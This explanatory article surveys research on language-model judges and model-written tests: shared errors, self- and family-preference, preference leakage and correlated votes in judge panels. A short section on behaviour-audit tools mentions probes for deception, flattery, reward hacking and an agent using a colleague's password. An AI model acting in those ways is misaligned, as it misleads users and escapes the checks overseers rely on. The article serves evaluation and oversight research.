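Most judges in production read an answer and assess it, which gives them a chance to detect a mistake they would have made themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested judges that work this way. It measured the similarity between two models with CAPA, a statistic like Cohen's kappa but with different definitions of observed and expected agreement.

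The observed agreement uses the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, so two models that rate the same two options almost equally still count as similar when they pick different ones. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If each model is right on 70% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means accuracy alone explains their agreement.

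Nine judges graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 fields. The judges did not see the correct answers. A multiple-choice version of the same questions supplied each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble strong judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It tended to be weaker for large judges but remained for all nine. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

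These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making the model worse. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they found that models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even when the models came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same on different data.

Those models all date from early 2025 or before, but newer measurements show similar patterns. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 480 questions to 15 leading models, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them. Those 16 are only 3.3% of the questions, but far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, and the gap remained with just one model per provider. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option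 87% of the time, though this figure is not directly comparable with the pairwise rates above.

Forecasting questions test models on answers that should not be in their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training barely changed the figure, to 0.78. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

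### Shared taste in style

Judges can also share preferences about what a good answer looks like. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often changes that should not matter flip a judge's verdict. Position bias had almost disappeared from the five LLM judges from 2026, but all five still had a bias linked to verbosity. The judges also tended to react to the same changes. Some rewrites that altered an answer's emotional tone flipped almost every judge's verdict, while others flipped almost none. A target system that happens to write in the favored way will therefore benefit with many judges at once.

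Whether a judge's preference for longer answers is an error depends on what people want. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that LLM judges rated longer answers higher, but the link almost disappeared after accounting for human ratings. In that data, the judges' preference for length mostly matched people's. A shop would need its own human ratings to find out whether its judge values length more than its customers do.

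### Does a judge favor its own outputs?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew much of the current attention to self-preference. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models without being told who wrote them. For every pair of models, the two judges' average probabilities of choosing their own summary added up to more than 1. Differences in quality cannot justify this excess, because both judges compared the same pairs of summaries and at most one summary in each pair can be better.

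GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, self-preference rose as recognition improved. This correlation suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues note that it is not proof. Their judges were also unstable by current standards. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its verdicts and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

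The main difficulty in this research is that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addressed this by using tasks whose answers can be checked with a program or an answer key. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly.

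For open-ended answers there is no key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained raters score each one, and fitted a regression for the score that each LLM judge gave. In simplified form it is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative).

The coefficient β measures how closely the judge's scores follow those of the human raters, γ is the self-bias, and λ is the family bias. In the paper's example, leniency is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer with a human score of 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

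The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Two older Claude models had almost no self-bias, Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, and neither the Llama nor the Mistral judges favored their families. The self-bias was comparable to a score difference of 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. That is still enough to affect rankings, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by about the same amount. The human scores are an imperfect reference because chance-corrected agreement between raters was low (0.28 on average).

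LLMs can replace the human raters, but their reference judgments may then share the faults of the judge being tested. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as "gold judges" and found that response style and a judge's post-training data both affected self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts. Two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

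Yang and colleagues measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the corresponding share for another model's answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral. Models that wrote better answers were not clearly less biased.

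Seven of the 20 models fell below the study's 80% threshold for picking the better answer even when the difference was large, so their bias scores mean little. The scores also include the effect of tastes that shape both how a model judges and how it writes. For example, a judge that prefers and writes long answers will choose its own more often, but the baseline will stay the same because it counts each pair of outside answers both ways round.

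### Same answers, different judges

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that a judge can easily look biased when its own family's answers are good. They had four families of open-weight models compare one another's answers, with 9,312 judgments in all. The obvious test of bias is whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than those of other families. The Qwen judge did, by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest by the panel's overall ranking. The Yi judge seemed unbiased on the same test because Yi's answers were the weakest.

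A better test keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. In the table, support is the share of comparisons a family won, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 |

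All four families gained from having a related judge, by 6.7 points on average. The effect did not shrink when the team controlled for human preferences on a smaller set of answers.

Judges may prefer answers from their own model family largely because the text is more familiar to them. An LLM assigns a probability to every token, the short unit of text it reads and writes, and these judges assigned roughly twice the probability to tokens from their own family. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues present this result as descriptive because it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. Their judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places, so the size of the effect may be different for the more consistent judges of 2026.

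### Favoritism or plain uncertainty?

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that the judge had answered wrongly. It measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one, then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question in its place. Any difference between the two results must come from something specific to the judge's own answer.

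On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. Gemma 2 9B did favor itself on open-ended prompts. Its support for its own inferior answers was 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the comparison with other models' answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, controlling for this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

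This is strong evidence that a judge's vote for its own answer isn't always favoritism, but it does little to reassure a team with a single product. The Llama judge still preferred a wrong answer to a better one one-third of the time. The control also removes the effect of shared false beliefs from the result, because the substitute answer may contain the same mistake as the original. The rates Kim and colleagues measured suggest this would happen often. A judge can therefore show no self-preference and still pass most of the target system's mistakes.

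Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 such sentences, 30 times. The models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the rest, while xAI's Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower.

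Most of those gaps reflected the quality of the selections, since other judges gave the same selections similar ratings. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the team controlled for quality and each judge's severity, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. A simple classifier could still identify the source model from its selections 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. This fits the idea that self-preference in ordinary text depends heavily on style, although picking story ingredients is very different from grading customer support.

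The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own and about 4.5 when it attributed the selection to another language model. Whether these attributions were true made almost no difference. A pipeline should therefore hide the author's identity from its judge.

Other studies with more conventional tasks have reached different conclusions:

- On medical questions, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked that same answer, even without names. Answers from the judge's family got about the same advantage. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, whereas the anonymous labels in the story experiment had increased ratings.
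- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detailed criteria do not remove the problem. It compared how readily judges gave undeserved credit to relatives and to other models. On coding tasks, the ratio was 11.91 for GPT-5, but for most judges it was close to 1. Two Llama judges were harder on their relatives in a health test, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78. A very high ratio can also occur when a judge rarely gives undeserved credit to anyone else.
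- All the judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, had some self-preference. It was relatively low for GPT-4o.
- Mukherjee and colleagues looked for family preference in their study of Indian languages and found none. After they removed differences in quality and general leniency, the effects for the three families were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations.

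Self-preference varies in size and direction with the judge, the task and the method of measurement. A team therefore can't rely on a standard correction, because a figure from one product may be wrong for another.

### Judges that grade their own students

Many companies train smaller models on answers written by a larger one. If a model related to the larger one later acts as judge, it may favor the smaller model, even though the judge and the smaller model have different names and makers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged head-to-head comparisons between these "student" models.

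The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The score averages this excess over both students. Since both teachers judge the same answers, a difference in the students' quality cannot by itself produce a high score.

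For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, which for evenly matched students would mean win rates of about 62% and 38%. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was −0.1%, so leakage does not occur between every pair of teachers. The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between judge and source of the training data | Preference leakage score |
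|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The teachers did not do this by recognizing their students. When asked to identify a student's answers, they did about as well as guessing, although a small trained classifier could tell the students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Style again explains part of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits lowered it by nearly the same amount. The leakage was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics.

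A shop that buys a small support model may not know whose answers the supplier used to train it. If the judge comes from the same source as those answers, switching to this model could raise the shop's pass rate without improving its support. The shop could not find the connection in its logs, and most developers do not disclose their training data.

### How shared errors distort scores and rankings

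A constant judge bias would make every score wrong but leave rankings intact. In practice the bias depends on the target system, as the weak and strong Helm models showed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper mainly about how many trusted labels a judge can save, write it as

judge bias = (1 − specificity) × share of bad outputs − (1 − sensitivity) × share of good outputs.

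For the shop this is 0.391 × 0.23 − 0.013 × 0.77 = 0.08, the same 8 points as before. The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. As a product improves, it gives fewer bad answers and more good ones, so the bias tends to move from positive to negative.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this can reverse a ranking completely. In their example, every question has two possible answers, and the judge's own answers serve as the key. Every model under test is strictly better than the judge, which means that it is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where the judge is wrong. If the judge's accuracy is a and a model's accuracy is m, the two agree on all the questions the judge gets right and on those that both get wrong. The judge therefore scores the model at

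a + (1 − m).

If the judge shares all of a model's mistakes, a more accurate model gets a lower score. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, a model with 85% accuracy scores 95%, a model with 95% accuracy scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%. Each extra right answer lowers the score because the judge still gets that question wrong and marks the model's answer as an error.

With more than two options, the models might make different mistakes from the judge. If each model repeats the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, the scores become 89%, 83% and 80%. The differences are smaller, but the order is still reversed.

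Real models rarely meet the condition exactly, because a better model usually fails on some questions that a weaker one gets right. Dorner and colleagues produced the reversal on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by having GPT-4 judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged ten leading models from 2024, and the ranking changed heavily but did not reverse.

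A high agreement rate gives little protection against judge bias. The second proof shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. The bias reaches that limit when all the disagreements are of the same kind, for instance when the judge passes some bad answers but never fails a good one. (There must be enough bad answers to pass or, in the opposite case, enough good ones to fail.) With an agreement rate of 90% and a true quality of 77%, the shop's dashboard could show anything from 67% to 87%.

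The maximum error is twice as large when comparing two products, because the judge may overrate one and underrate the other. At 90% agreement, the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them reliably would require agreement above 99% for every model, unless the team knows more about the judge's errors. This is a worst case, and a judge whose errors affect two versions of a product equally can still rank them correctly.

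Shared errors can come very close to the worst case. Suppose the shop's developers notice the outdated refund deadline and fix the assistant. The 900 answers that said 30 days now say 14 days, and everything else, including the judge, stays the same.

| | Old assistant | Corrected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that pass | 900 | 0 |
| Right answers that fail | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
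| True quality | 77% | 86% |
| Pass rate on the dashboard | 85% | 76% |
| Judge bias | +8 points | −10 points |

Quality has risen by nine points, but the dashboard shows a fall of nine. If the shop releases only versions that score at least as well as the current one, its customers will keep getting the wrong deadline.

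## What changes when models also write the tests?

So far the shop has tested its assistant on real customer questions. A new product or language may not have any yet, so a team may have a language model write the test questions and sometimes the reference answers. The judge can still accept wrong answers, but now the test can also leave out questions the assistant would get wrong.

### Failures that the test never samples

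Suppose 10% of the shop's real messages concern orders that arrived in two parcels, and the assistant answers 32% of these correctly and 82% of the rest. Its true quality is then 0.10 × 32% + 0.90 × 82% = 77%. If the model that writes the test produces only questions about single parcels, the assistant's true quality on that test is 82%.

Trusted labels on the test answers do not close this gap. An expert could grade every answer without a mistake and would still report 82%. In general,

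quality = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …,

where each w is the share of one type of question and each q is the quality of the answers to it. A judge's errors distort the q values. A model that writes the test changes the weights, and a type of question that it never writes has a weight of zero.

The omissions do more harm if they are related to the target system's weaknesses, and Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they are in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Three models wrote texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, for translation into English. When a model also had to write the reference translation, its texts became easier to translate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error score from an independent translation metric fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The other two models' scores fell much less, from 5.33 to 4.76 and from 4.07 to 3.89. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model tends to avoid texts it cannot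 translate well, but a test of that model needs those texts to reveal its weaknesses.

### Tests that favor their author

The main experiment separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English, with 200 texts per language. In one setup, a model wrote the texts and the independent metric graded the translations. In another, the texts came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and a model graded the translations. In the last, the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations.

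Xu and colleagues turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average ranks when one model both wrote and graded the test. The averages are all below 2 because tied translations share the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
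| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Each model ranks first on the test it wrote, so a team choosing a translator would get a different winner from each test. Claude ranks last on both of the other models' tests. Self-bias is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative value means the test favors the model that wrote it. Gemini's self-bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261.

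| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the answers | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote the tests and graded than when they only wrote the tests. The comparison with grading alone is less clear. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both, although the different source texts rule out a direct comparison. The experiment also has no human ranking of these translations and uses the other two models' judgments as the standard, so a model that was the best could look biased. But the three can't all be the best, so at least two of the three self-rankings are wrong.

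The likely cause is that models write repetitively in languages they are weak in. Long runs of repeated words appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about cell phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the passage into English without the repetition. A model seems to handle the quirks in its own text somewhat better than competing models do.

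More varied texts reduce self-bias somewhat. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 texts from each model that overlapped least with that model's other texts, and compared them with 50 random ones. With the independent metric as grader, self-bias shrank from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.053 to +0.045. When the model that wrote the texts also graded them, Gemini's bias still shrank (from −0.342 to −0.250), but GPT-4.1's and Claude's hardly changed. The prompts had asked for a range of topics, styles and lengths throughout, but this had not prevented the bias.

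Self-bias may be a smaller problem for teams that work in English. On chatbot questions written in English, it was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, compared with −0.385 and −0.180 in Bemba. GPT-4.1 was the exception, at about −0.2 in both languages. The size of the quality gap between the models being compared also matters. Three weaker open-weight models ranked in the same order whichever of the three models wrote the test, so the bias is most harmful when a team compares products of similar quality.

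### Wrong reference answers

In tasks with a single right answer, unlike translation, a mistake in the answer key matters more than the choice or wording of the questions. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a math test and a language-understanding test, then take all the tests. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy, and defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written benchmark. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60% on a test, an average model with a self-bias of 0.103 would score about 66% on its own test.

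Yuan and colleagues then changed one ingredient of the test at a time:

| Source of the bias | How they isolated it | Math | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's own questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | Human-written questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

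Wrong answers in the answer key account for 67% of the three effects combined in math and 80% in language understanding. The second row's figure is less certain because it uses OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, but the third row uses human questions and labels.

When a model writes the tests, the answer key can share the errors of the model being tested, just as a judge can. If a model that has only the shop's old refund policy writes the refund question, the reference answer will be 30 days, and even a judge that follows the reference perfectly will pass the outdated answer.

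To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues propose having several models write the test. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before settling the answer key. The final test then draws questions from every model, with more from those whose results agree best with the pooled results. On math, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing questions from different models brought it down to 0.022, and the weighting to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, while the process used about 30% more tokens. The correlation between models' scores and their scores on human-written benchmarks also rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

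Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias because the mistakes unique to each model now favor it on only a fraction of the questions. Mistakes the models share stay in the answer key. According to o3-mini's checks, the share of correct reference answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong after self-bias had almost disappeared. The weighting could even make a shared mistake worse, because a model that is right where the others are wrong agrees less with the pool and contributes fewer questions.

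### Behavior audits run by models

Some tests look for tendencies, such as flattery or deception, that appear only over a long conversation. Writing such conversations by hand is slow, so in October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates most of the work. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target system calls, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and later handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions.

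The average score depends on the mix of seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors and had judges from three developers score each transcript. It cautions that scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the share of seeds that could bring out a given behavior is "largely arbitrary". A team therefore can't use a deception score of 0.05 to estimate how often its product will deceive customers.

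*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that also automates writing the seeds. The researcher describes a behavior and may add example transcripts. Models then work out what to look for, write the scenarios, act them out and grade the results. In the tool's successor, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model also writes the scoring rubric.

Bloom's developers checked its judge by labeling 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Both models probably benefited because the developers had refined the judge's prompts on their failures. The transcripts covered 12 behaviors, with three to four transcripts each, so the check supports the judge in general but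 can't establish its accuracy on any one behavior.

A second check used models with known faults. The developers instructed models to show ten different quirks, such as growing steadily more cheerful, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave these models clearly higher scores than the ordinary versions for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show just as often.

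In this check, the developers had specified which quirk Bloom should look for, but the result still depended on which model played the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the cheerful model scored only about one point above the ordinary one on a ten-point scale; with other models, the gap was about six points. A good judge would not have helped, because the behavior barely appeared in the transcripts.

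Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found the same sensitivity in Petri. They tested for reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Across pairings, giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase, which suggests that the auditor had mainly lacked the idea for the right kind of scenario. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The audit alone cannot show which of these scores is closest to the target's behavior in real use.

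Refusals by the auditing or grading model also leave gaps in the results. When Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to audit compliance with harmful requests, safeguards blocked it in two of the three conditions, and the researchers had to drop those audits from the analysis. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly ones involving cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. If a pipeline averages only the scores it receives, these topics count for less in the result, even though failures there could do the most damage.

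### Bringing outside information into the test

Real user inputs are the most direct remedy for missing cases, because customers ask about split parcels whether or not a model would have thought of them. A model can also use real inputs as a starting point. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor model continue it. They ran 900 audits and checked the behavior judges by hand. On a subset of 90, a judge model compared the transcripts with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and audits invented from scratch 29%. The real sessions supplied only the setting, though, and Lim and Neo still chose the three situations to test, such as whether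 an agent would use a colleague's password after its own had failed.

Real traffic contains few examples of rare or new situations, so people who know the subject have to write those cases. Anthropic advises people writing Petri seeds to draw on real incidents, try each draft on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. When seeds were vague, the auditor filled the gaps with implausible details, and adding concrete background often fixed this.

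Reference answers also need a source outside the models. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand research papers, using public exchanges between reviewers and authors. The questions come from the reviewers, and the reference answers come from the papers' authors. Language models only split the exchanges into single points, reworded them as questions and answers, and filtered out poor ones. Human annotators then checked the validation and test sets and removed another 8.87% of the items. At five to six minutes per question, checking the 15,682 that remained would take 1,300 to 1,600 hours.

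As a much smaller first step for the shop, whoever changes the return period from 30 days to 14 could add one refund question to the test that day, with the new deadline as its reference answer.

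## Can more judges, different judges or better-informed judges remove shared errors?

The new test question will expose the outdated refund deadline, but the shop also wants to catch mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. It could add judges from other companies and take a majority vote, switch to a judge that works differently, or give its current judge more information.

### The case for panels

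The argument for voting is much older than AI. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that decides yes-or-no questions. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and eventually approaches certainty. With three judges that are each right on 90% of answers, the majority is right with probability

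0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the cases where exactly two are. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, applied this idea to LLM judges. Their panel consisted of three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The table gives agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of factual questions.

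| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. Its lead over its own best member was tiny, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than that member. On a harder test with HotpotQA questions, the gap between the panel's score for a model and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models. With GPT-3.5 as the only judge, the standard deviation was 6.1 points, which is enough to change a ranking.

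The judges in these question-answering tests all had a reference answer from a human annotator, so they mainly had to compare two texts. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because it used too much of its own background knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about factual mistakes shared by a whole panel, because the reference already contained the right fact.

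Panels also protect against a judge that malfunctions. *RoPoLL* (2026) tested panels with up to 30% of scores corrupted, for example by inverting them or setting them to zero. The typical error fell sharply when a panel grew from one judge to three, but adding a fourth made almost no difference. When the corrupted scores were extremely far from the real ones, averaging the judges' scores produced errors at least ten times as large as combining them with a method that resists outliers.

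### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, but Kim and colleagues had already found that pairs of models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how shared mistakes affect a panel of judges. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the truth.

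Kohli first calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlate. The average over all pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this figure into a number of effective votes. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of their error by k. If every pair of votes has a correlation of φ, averaging divides the variance only by

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For this panel, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

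To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes. The table compares the simulation with the real panel on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The first three test reasoning about sentences, and the fourth, RewardBench, tests the ability to pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Nine independent judges (simulated) | Real panel | Best single judge |
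|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Their agreement was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%), while independent judges of this quality would have been right on about 99.98%.

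Disagreement among the judges was still a useful warning, since about 250 of the panel's 280 errors were on items where they disagreed. But a team that sent only those items to human reviewers would miss the other 29 errors.

Most of the correlation is not explained by ambiguous items, which people also disagree about. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimated that ten human labels would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

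Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average error correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

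More sophisticated ways of counting votes did not solve the problem either. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy reached 72.2%, but this uses trusted labels. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A method that also took the correlations into account closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

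### Why panels can still be worth having

Kohli explains the earlier favorable results by noting that a panel easily beats an average judge. On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an average of 67.5% for the nine judges, but it did not improve on the best judge. The figures from Verga and colleagues fit this account, since their panel and its best member never differed by more than 0.014 in kappa.

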